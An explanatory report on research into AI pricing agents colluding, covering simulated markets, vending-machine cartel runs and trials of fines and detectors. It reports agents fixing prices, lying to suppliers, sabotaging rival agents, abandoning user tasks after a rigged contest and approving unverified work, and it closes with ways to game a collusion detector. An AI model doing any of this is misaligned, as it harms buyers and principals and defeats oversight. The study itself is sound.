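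The commitment effect in Melbourne depends on who can see whose prices and how quickly they can respond, so it could arise whether people or agents set the prices. An agent that loses a data feed its rivals still have might hold its price high for the same reason Coles did. But if the rivals also post their prices online, the agent could look them up, and the commitment would disappear.

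## Experiments with agents that cannot send messages

Simulated markets let economists study agents against a known competitive baseline and change one thing at a time. If the agents cannot send messages, any coordination between them has to happen through their prices.

### The standard market

Most of these experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products that cost $1 each to make. In every period they set their prices at the same time, then see both prices and their own sales and profit. Seller 1's share of the potential buyers is

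exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [1 + exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The 1 in the brackets represents people who buy nothing. A seller that cuts its price gains some of these people and some of its rival's customers, but not all of them, because some buyers prefer the other product.

With 100 potential buyers, two competing sellers each charge $1.47 and earn about $22.30 per period. A monopolist selling both products would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 on each. About 94 people buy at the competitive price, and 73 at the monopoly price. Experimenters usually hide the demand formula, so the agents have to work out from their own sales how buyers respond to prices.

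### Programs that learned by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues filled this market with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table estimating how much profit, now and later, each price would bring after each possible pair of prices in the previous period. After each period, the program adjusts the estimate for the price it just charged towards the profit it earned plus its best estimate for what comes next. At first it often picks prices at random, but over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

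Pairs of these programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to coordinate. If one program undercut the other, its rival responded with a price cut, and Fish and colleagues describe this punishment as fading over several periods.

These programs learn too slowly for most businesses. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained similar programs in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Following Calvano's method, they treated learning as complete only when the programs' preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 periods, which would take more than eleven years for a shop that changed its prices every hour.

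Economists also disagree about why the prices were high, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises the dispute. Some researchers found that programs can get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Others found that prices may end up competitive if a program also learns from what it would have earned at the prices it didn't choose.

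### Language models and the wording of their instructions

A language model needs no such training period. Fish and colleagues put pairs of agents built on GPT-4 into the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own results, and wrote down plans and insights for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention coordination or that the competitor was also software.

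The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Agents given the second version charged $1.69 on average and earned $28.62, a collusion index of 0.55. Agents given the first version charged significantly more and earned close to monopoly profits, though their prices sometimes went above the monopoly level.

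A shopkeeper could easily write the first version without any thought of collusion. When the researchers asked agents with each version whether undercutting usually sells more, the agents answered yes every time, so the difference wasn't a matter of knowledge.

Fish and colleagues then told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, less patient sellers find collusion harder to sustain. But over 12 runs the average price was again $1.69, and the agents wrote more often than before about avoiding price wars. One possible reason is that the instruction drew their attention to the future.

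To test whether such writing affects prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged about 4 cents more than it originally had. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Both effects are real but small, roughly 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and the unit cost.

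In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. Over 21 runs, the agents charged $1.79 on average and earned $27.19, an index of 0.43. GPT-5.2 still kept prices high, but it earned less than GPT-4 had.

### Impatience, missing data and more sellers

Keppo and colleagues used a smaller model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and ran each condition ten times. A run ended when the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to care only about the current period settled at $1.47. When one agent was patient and the other was not, the price was $1.62.

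Patience mattered here, whereas in the GPT-4 experiment a general remark about preferring earlier profit made no difference. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents an exact discount factor, which may be easier to act on, but they also used a different model, which could also explain the difference.

In another condition, one of two patient agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, and the average price fell from $1.80 to $1.58. In Melbourne, by contrast, margins rose after Coles lost its detailed view of other retailers' prices. In both cases, the uninformed seller kept its price steady and its rival charged slightly less. But the starting points differed. Two informed DeepSeek agents were already holding prices close to the monopoly level, while Melbourne's retailers had regularly undercut each other until their margins were near zero.

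Keppo and colleagues also tested markets with more than two patient sellers. They report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they compared every market with the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last column of the table uses each market's own competitive price.

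| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Reported increase | Increase over own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Having more than three sellers still helped buyers, but five agents didn't come as close to competition as the reported 3% suggests. Their prices never settled, and the $1.51 is an average of the lowest price in each run's final period, so most of the five probably charged more. With three sellers, the agents charged exactly the monopoly price, but that price is also twice the unit cost, a round number that agents might choose for other reasons.

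A smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini shows why price alone can mislead as a measure of collusion. Two patient agents charged $2.31, far above the monopoly price. At that price each earns only about $23.90, little more than under competition. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the price to $2.00, which Keppo and colleagues interpret as weaker collusion. But at $2.00 each seller earns about $33.30, close to the monopoly maximum, so the change helped buyers while also bringing the sellers closer to what a successful cartel would earn.

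### Mixing different models

Competing firms may well buy their agents from different suppliers. Keppo and colleagues found that switching one of the two agents to a 14-billion-parameter model made little difference to prices, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled and were only 2–8% above the competitive level. The researchers suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithms.

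Lee's results make this suggestion look less reliable. Lee tested the cheapest models from four suppliers in a market with four sellers, with the models' reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. The table shows eight of the combinations, with buyers' surplus on a scale from 0 (the monopoly outcome) to 1 (competition).

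| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
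| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Mixing Gemini with Claude produced more collusion than either model alone, while a market with one agent of each model was close to competitive. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices and when they stop adjusting. Gemini agents always opened at $3.00 and Claude agents at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before both models mostly stopped reacting, so a market that had started higher tended to stay higher. DeepSeek agents undercut for longer. GPT agents kept drifting towards each other's latest prices, and two of them were enough to stop most markets from settling.

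In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept prices up but earned less than the DeepSeek agents. They charged about 6 cents more, and once prices had settled, a Gemini agent that had just been undercut cut its own price only about a fifth of the time. An investigator who looked for the firm with the highest profits could therefore miss the firm whose agent was keeping prices up.

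None of the seven mixing effects remains statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, although the one-of-each market passes a second test. The ranking of models will also change as suppliers replace them. In another experiment that Lee mentions, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of models from different suppliers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A regulator therefore can't assume that a market is safe just because its sellers use models from different suppliers.

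### High prices that nobody enforces

The four GPT agents in Lee's experiment charged well above the monopoly price on average but earned less than they would have under competition, so they weren't running a successful cartel. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted to around $3, where few people buy. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening $3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

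Even profitable high prices may have an innocent explanation. An agent might choose a round number, add a fixed markup to its cost, or fail to discover that a lower price would earn more. In a cartel, a seller keeps its price high because it would lose money if it undercut the others and they responded.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test whether sellers punish price cuts. They copy a running market and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and earn about $32.80 each. If one cuts to $1.63, it earns $36.70 that period and its rival earns $23.00. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next period, when the first seller has returned to $1.81, their earnings are reversed, so the first seller loses $9.80 after gaining $3.90. If the rival ignores the cut, the first seller keeps its gain.

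Even a seller that cares only about current profit partly matches a competitor's price cut. In this market, it lowers its own price by 29–44% of the cut. The rival's response therefore counts as enforcement only if it is larger than this and makes the cut unprofitable.

Q-learning programs passed this test. They responded to a price cut with one about 1.3 times as large, and the program that cut first lost money. The critics are right that learning errors can raise prices, but in this version of the market a real threat of punishment supported the high prices.

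Of nine pricing agents built by prompting language models, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished a rival's price cut, by matching it almost exactly. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the other agents that kept prices high did so by following rules of thumb. When Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten, which shouldn't affect a seller's strategy, most of these agents' prices moved much closer to or further from the competitive level.

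These results also weaken part of the evidence from Fish and colleagues, who found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price and considered this consistent with rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that had no reason to punish anyone, because it was instructed to care only about the current period.

Two pairs of agents can charge the same price for different reasons. Tran and Yu trained a very small language model against a rival that always copied its last price, and the model learned to charge $2.00, twice its cost. Another copy, trained against a rival that often undercut it, learned to match price cuts. When each trained model played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about $2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. An agent in the first pair could profit from a 10% price cut because the other agent didn't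 respond, whereas in the second pair the other agent matched the cut and the agent that made it lost money. This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs and did not deter cuts of 5% or less.

The test would miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating. Tran and Yu also tested only one model from a commercial supplier, GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort in the pricing market. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what today's strongest models would do.

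### Why the cause matters for design

Buyers pay the same whether agents enforce a high price or set it by mistake, but the remedies differ. If agents enforce the price, a designer can try to make undercutting harder to detect or punish, for instance by withholding rivals' price histories. If the price is a mistake, the agent needs to understand demand better. Its principal also has a reason to want this, because undercutting would earn more.

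Correcting a mistake doesn't necessarily lead to competition, however. An agent that understands demand better will also find the monopoly price more easily. In the GPT-5-mini runs, a fall from $2.31 to $2.00 would bring two sellers closer to monopoly profits. A designer who has corrected such a mistake should run the forced price cut again to see whether the agent now punishes rivals.

The way a firm connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model itself. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. This is a tough test, because competition should push the price down almost to cost. They paired seven conventional learning programs in every possible way, and 25 of the 28 markets had become competitive after ten million periods.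 The exception was one program that kept prices near the maximum when paired with a copy of itself. It doesn't account for a rival's future reactions, so the threat of punishment can't explain its high prices.

Language-model agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. When agents instead received only a summary of their own past profits every 25 periods and responded with a probability for each possible price, prices moved towards the competitive level. The two setups differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

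When the researchers put different arrangements in the same market, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only an agent's instructions and underlying model could miss the cause of high prices. Their result also supports Keppo's finding that access to rivals' past prices deserves attention.

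### Trading agents and other investors

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied a similar problem in financial markets. In their model, several speculators have private information about an asset's value, and each trades on that information using a learning program. Buying an undervalued asset pushes up its price, which reduces the profit on every further unit. The speculators can therefore earn more as a group if each trades less.

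In Tran and Yu's version, suppose two traders learn that an asset is worth $1 more than everyone else thinks. If they compete, each buys about 0.71 units, and together they push the price up by 67 cents on average. If they form a cartel, each buys 0.53 units, and the price rises by only 50 cents. Each trader then earns an eighth more, the price reflects less of what they know, and an investor selling at that moment receives 17 cents less per unit.

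Other investors therefore bear the harm. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that collusion made prices less informative and reduced liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises two ways the researchers found for the programs to end up trading too little. In the first, each program holds back because the others would punish aggressive trading. This happens only when prices don't already reflect too much of the available information and the speculators' advantage over other investors isn't too large. The second is a shared learning error, which the summary calls "artificial stupidity". A program tries a large order, loses money because of random trading by others, and wrongly learns that large orders are bad. This error can persist even in efficient markets.

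Tran and Yu found the learning error in their own version of this market. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel's level. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to trade more, its rivals didn't react and it made a larger profit. The error disappeared when the traders also learned from what other orders would have earned. If real trading programs make the same error, a regulator looking for threats of punishment would find none, although other investors would still be worse off.

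In more recent work by Dou and Goldstein, the victims are instead positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors.

### Are these markets too simple?

In the simulated market, a few sellers each offer one product over hundreds of nearly identical periods, and these conditions all make coordination easier. Real sellers face changing demand, stock many products and may not know who all their competitors are. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities.

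They also tested some of these complications and found that prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied randomly, when one seller had a better product, and when the two agents had different instructions. The last case resembles Lee's mixed markets, since the agent with the more aggressive instructions charged less and earned more.

Similar behaviour appears in other kinds of market. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two bidders valued an item equally, so competition should push both bids up to its full value. Agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments kept an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, at the seller's expense, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with two firms and two products, in which each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more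 cheaply.

The evidence from more advanced learning programs is mixed. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes work in which such programs reached high prices in richer simulations, with much less training than Q-learning needs. But Bichler and colleagues found that PPO, a widely used program of this kind, moved towards competitive prices in the markets they studied.

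These replies answer the claim that high prices are a quirk of one artificial market. The figures still can't be used to forecast prices in real markets, because the results vary so much with the model, the instructions and the number of sellers. Some of the highest prices would probably not last in a real market, since a shop owner whose agent charged $3.00 and lost most of its customers would soon intervene.

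Language models may also have been trained on some of the many published economics papers that discuss this market. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that such material influences how agents set prices. If so, an agent might recognise the textbook problem in the experiment and behave differently in a real shop. Fish and colleagues also suggest that their results could understate the danger, because their agents could communicate only through prices, and agents in real markets may have other channels.

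## Experiments with agents that can send messages

Agents that share a private channel can agree on prices quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game that the company ran with three to eight competing agents. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that a price war would cost them all money, and offered to coordinate on which niches each would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

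When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by reading each other's prices on a public listings board and matching them to the penny. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, the number of runs or the exact instructions, so it's hard to tell how much the messages added. Matching prices are also weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because competition between sellers of identical products drives them all to the same price, just above cost. The price floors the agents agreed on are better evidence, since sellers who intend to compete don't need a common minimum.

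The messages probably helped most with the first of Stigler's three tasks, reaching a common understanding. In Lee's markets, where agents could only watch each other's prices, Gemini and Claude agents took about 30 periods to settle. The comparison is rough because the markets and models were different.

Anthropic also blames the collusion on similarity between agents. In one of its software projects, 18 of 30 agents that used the same model and started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. But similarity can also undermine cooperation. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone betrays. Although they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

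### Dividing up a market

Splitting up niches is a form of market division, in which competitors each keep to their own products or areas. Language-model agents had already done this without messages in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). The same model ran two firms, each deciding how much to make of two products. Each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm's unit costs were 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and its rival's were the reverse.

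Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit, with no instruction to collude. It saw the past 15 rounds of quantities, prices, market shares and profits, and kept private notes from one round to the next. It didn't know its rival's costs or that the game would last 50 rounds.

If the two firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only the product it can make more cheaply and restricts output like a monopolist, it sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800. Buyers then get 67% of the surplus they would get under competition. In a run that Lin and colleagues present as textbook collusion, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the products completely between them, and buyers got about 73% of the competitive surplus.

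Agents never returned to a market they had left, although returning would have earned them up to 200 extra in the first round. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents expected retaliation, but the agents may simply have stopped considering a product that had earned them little. Forcing an agent back into the market, much as Tran and Yu forced price cuts, would help to tell these explanations apart.

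Some specialisation is efficient because each firm makes what it can make more cheaply. But GPT-4.1 agents also divided the products when the costs were 49 and 50, so specialising saved almost nothing. Many of the six models in the study divided the products, but only a few also restricted output enough to leave buyers worse off.

Bidders can divide an auction market by taking turns. In *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi describes auction experiments by Agrawal and colleagues in which agents could chat. The agents chose a winner, which bid low while the others stayed out. If an agent broke the arrangement, the others punished it by bidding competitively for a while.

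### Cartels among vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, gives agents much more to do. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Its instructions make profit the primary goal and its final bank balance the only measure of success. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and collaborate, but each receives its own score.

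In the February 2026 run, the instructions also told agents to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, according to the fan site Claude World. Claude Opus 4.6 came up with the idea of a cartel by itself. It persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It told one rival that it was already coordinating with another, the magazine Inc. reported. After the price of water rose to $3, it wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", according to Futurism.

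The agents had permission to collaborate and a strong instruction to make money, but Opus 4.6 itself chose to collaborate on prices. Andon Labs has since repeated the test with newer models.

| Arena run in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 initiated collusion |
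| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

A single run can show that a model is able to form a cartel, but not how often it will. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that concerned coordination was more than twice as large.

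The July run shows how easily an agreement can break down. All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, so it needed only 1.6% more sales to come out ahead. Buyers saved just one cent a bottle, so breaking a cartel helps them little unless the other sellers respond with deeper cuts.

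Opus 5 broke eleven agreements in that run, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 also offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, again unprompted. This offer combines a real saving with a higher price for buyers, as does the arrangement between the two sellers who share vans and fix output.

Agents that are better at spotting lies are harder to defraud, but economic theory suggests that they could also run more stable cartels when members report unverified sales figures. Anthropic tested this skill by having an agent choose routes using overlapping reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

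Claude Opus 5 earned its record average balance of $11,182 running a vending machine alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links that figure to the cartel run. In the July Arena run, it made about $7,000 and finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic also reports that agents could send complaints to management but always received the same automatic reply, that their report "may or may not be acted upon". Real cartels risk fines, so the agents might have behaved differently if somebody had answered the complaints.

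### Why the newer models refused

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5, released about two months later, considered collusion about thirty times, rejected it each time and never took part. These roughly thirty refusals are stronger evidence of a change than the four games without a cartel, because a model that colluded in half of its games would still have a one in sixteen chance of playing four without colluding.

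The three sellers in September together finished with about $26,600 on average, compared with about $17,600 in July. The models were different, so this doesn't show that the July cartel lost money, but it is another sign that high profits don't reliably indicate collusion.

Refusing to fix prices didn't make Opus 5.5 harmless either. It still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers.

Changes in training may explain part of the variation between models. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that Anthropic traced Claude's conduct in the Arena to business-specific training and to training that made it more resistant to hostile agents. Anderson adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. This overstates the change in price fixing, because Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model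 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models did. Andon Labs also thought that when Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it tended to do so because it feared the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. A model that fears consequences may collude when it expects nobody to find out.

A model may treat a simulated business as a game, just as people who are honest at work may bluff in a board game. The instruction to maximise a bank balance encourages this. But Opus 5.5 was also told to maximise its balance and refused to collude, so the instruction doesn't make collusion inevitable.

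These accounts are good evidence that agents will agree to fix prices, but they don't show how much buyers lost, because none of them compares the cartel's prices with what the same agents would have charged independently.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

A firm that finds its agent has joined a cartel might change the agent's incentives or replace it. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both steps outside a market. Pairs of agents had to verify each other's work under a rule that was impossible to satisfy, and they were rewarded for accepting that work. They began to approve work they hadn't verified, sometimes after explicitly agreeing to do so. The third party here is anyone who relies on the checks.

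Cahyono saved each pair's history at that point and resumed it under new conditions. Pairs continued to approve unverified work after learning that the reward had stopped, and a penalty had no significant effect. When a new agent replaced one of the pair, the collusion ended, but the remaining agent still approved some unverified work. If the reward was still available, collusion resumed, even when the newcomer was a different model. Q-learning pricing programs, by contrast, stop colluding when they face a new rival.

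The agents' memory sustained their collusion. Erasing the whole memory ended the collusion in every case, but erasing part of it often didn't. If a firm replaces its agent's model but keeps the old agent's notes, the collusion might therefore continue.

Collusion also stopped immediately when Cahyono repaired the fault that had made proper checking impossible. This result may not apply to pricing, because sellers collude for extra profit and there is no comparable fault to repair.

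### Sabotage and truces in a shared workspace

Anthropic's August report also describes sabotage in a separate experiment that didn't involve prices. Anthropic instructed three copies of the same model to each rewrite a program in a different programming language. The copies shared one machine, and at first none had any information about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time.

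With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some truces came only after one agent had locked the others out.

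The agents often made peace through notes in the shared files and in the descriptions of their code changes. They apologised, explained their conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in. A company that wants to keep two agents from communicating therefore has to consider every file that both can edit, not just their email. Even a complete record of their messages may not reveal everything they communicate, because agents can hide messages in ordinary text.

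Some truces harmed the agents' own principals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. After Rust won, the other agents abandoned the tasks their users had set them. Their principals hadn't agreed to the contest or its rules, so an agreement that satisfies every agent may still fail the people they act for.

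### When communication helps outsiders

The messages in Anthropic's pricing game could hardly have helped buyers, because the sellers had no way to cut costs together, such as by sharing delivery vans. Experiments outside pricing offer some evidence that communication can benefit third parties.

For example, Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents that each worked alone on an assigned part of the code found 21. Finding and fixing such flaws benefits the people who use the software.

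This comparison overstates the forum's advantage, because the group processed about four times as many tokens and made about half of its discoveries in places where the solitary agents had not been told to look. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. But only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so using both methods protects users better than using either alone. The agents on the forum also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

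Agents can also cause problems by failing to coordinate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no good way to take turns. Each checked the queue up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help agents agree on common rules, but says this would depend on the model and its instructions.

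Agents that can message each other don't always do so effectively. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts among them. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, so they could find the right one only by sharing what each knew privately. Across 400 attempts per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

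Most of these groups did worse at pooling facts than Anthropic's pricing agents did at agreeing on a price floor. This may be because a price floor benefits every seller in the conversation, whereas an agent with an inconvenient fact has to argue against the rest of its group.

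## Trials of measures against collusion between agents

Competition authorities try to make price floors less attractive by changing what sellers gain or lose by joining a cartel. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, sorts the measures people use against collusion into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents. The paper reports no experiments of its own, but other researchers have tried some of the measures.

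| Measure | Human example | Version for agents | Trials with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from public contracts | Lower rewards, loss of tools, suspension | Fines on language-model agents, a penalty for learning programs |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report, bounties for informers | A related rule that protects the first seller to cut its price |
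| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks on bids | Activity logs, overseer agents, random audits | An automatic detector that triggers fines |
| Market design | Sealed bids, easier entry for newcomers | Less information about rivals, a changing mix of agents | Advance orders from buyers, promotion of cheaper sellers, mixing different models |
| Governance | Independent monitors, staff rotation | Staged release, outside oversight, a shutdown switch | Proposals only |

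One governance proposal is that the team tuning an agent for profit should have no say over the thresholds that trigger a penalty. Idowu and colleagues describe no trial of this, or of having agents report each other.

### Fines for language-model agents

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested fines in the two-firm, two-product market that Lin and colleagues had used. They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions.

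In the first condition, the agents had no rules. In the second, a notice in their instructions prohibited them from coordinating output, restricting output or dividing up the products, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. Nothing happened to agents that ignored the notice.

In the third condition, a program checked both firms' output every round. It looked for the two firms changing output in the same direction at the same time or keeping their output unusually similar, and for either firm dominating or concentrating on one product. A first offence brought a warning. Further offences brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension of several rounds. A firm could reduce its fines by behaving better for two rounds. Every round, each agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to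 recover.

The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how much the firms had specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with a competitive market.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

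The enforced rules lowered the average grade in all six combinations of models, including three that paired models from different suppliers. The written prohibition had mixed effects. With two Grok-4 Fast agents, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two GPT-5 Mini agents it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs, so either change could be partly due to chance.

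The Competition and Markets Authority's advice to consider adding explicit constraints against collusion therefore looks insufficient on its own, at least for these models. But all three were light, cheap models, and Claude Opus 5.5 later refused to fix prices in Andon Labs' simulation. Training may prevent collusion even where a notice in the instructions does not.

A fine deters collusion if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. In this market, complete market division raises each firm's profit by 356 per round, to 1,800. A fine of 35% of that profit is 630, so it cancels the gain if the detector catches the firms in at least 56% of rounds. With a 100% fine, the detector needs to catch them in only 20% of rounds.

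Reading the rules was not enough to make the agents comply. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had none of these. The firms' combined profit was 16% lower than with no rules, but part of that drop was the fines themselves, so it doesn't measure how much buyers gained. The notices also told agents to diversify their production. The trial had no condition with notices but no fines, so it can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the repeated advice.

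### Getting past the detector

The grades in this trial depend on specialisation and dominance, two of the signs that trigger a fine. An agent could therefore avoid fines and receive a good grade without lowering its prices. The table shows some possibilities in the same market, with unit costs of 40 and 50.

| What the firms do | Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Grade |
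|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 | 0 |
| Both cut all output by 18% | 38.2 and 21.8 | 70 | 1,582 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Specialise, total output unchanged | 73.3 and 0 | 63.3 | 1,711 | 2,689 | 4 |
| Specialise and restrict output | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 4 |

If both firms cut all their output by 18%, buyers lose a third of their surplus, yet the firms receive the best grade because their market shares haven't changed. If they make the cuts gradually, the detector's four signs may all be absent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose testing the rules for such loopholes. Idowu and colleagues expect agents to try other evasions, such as adding random noise to their decisions or rotating between collusive patterns.

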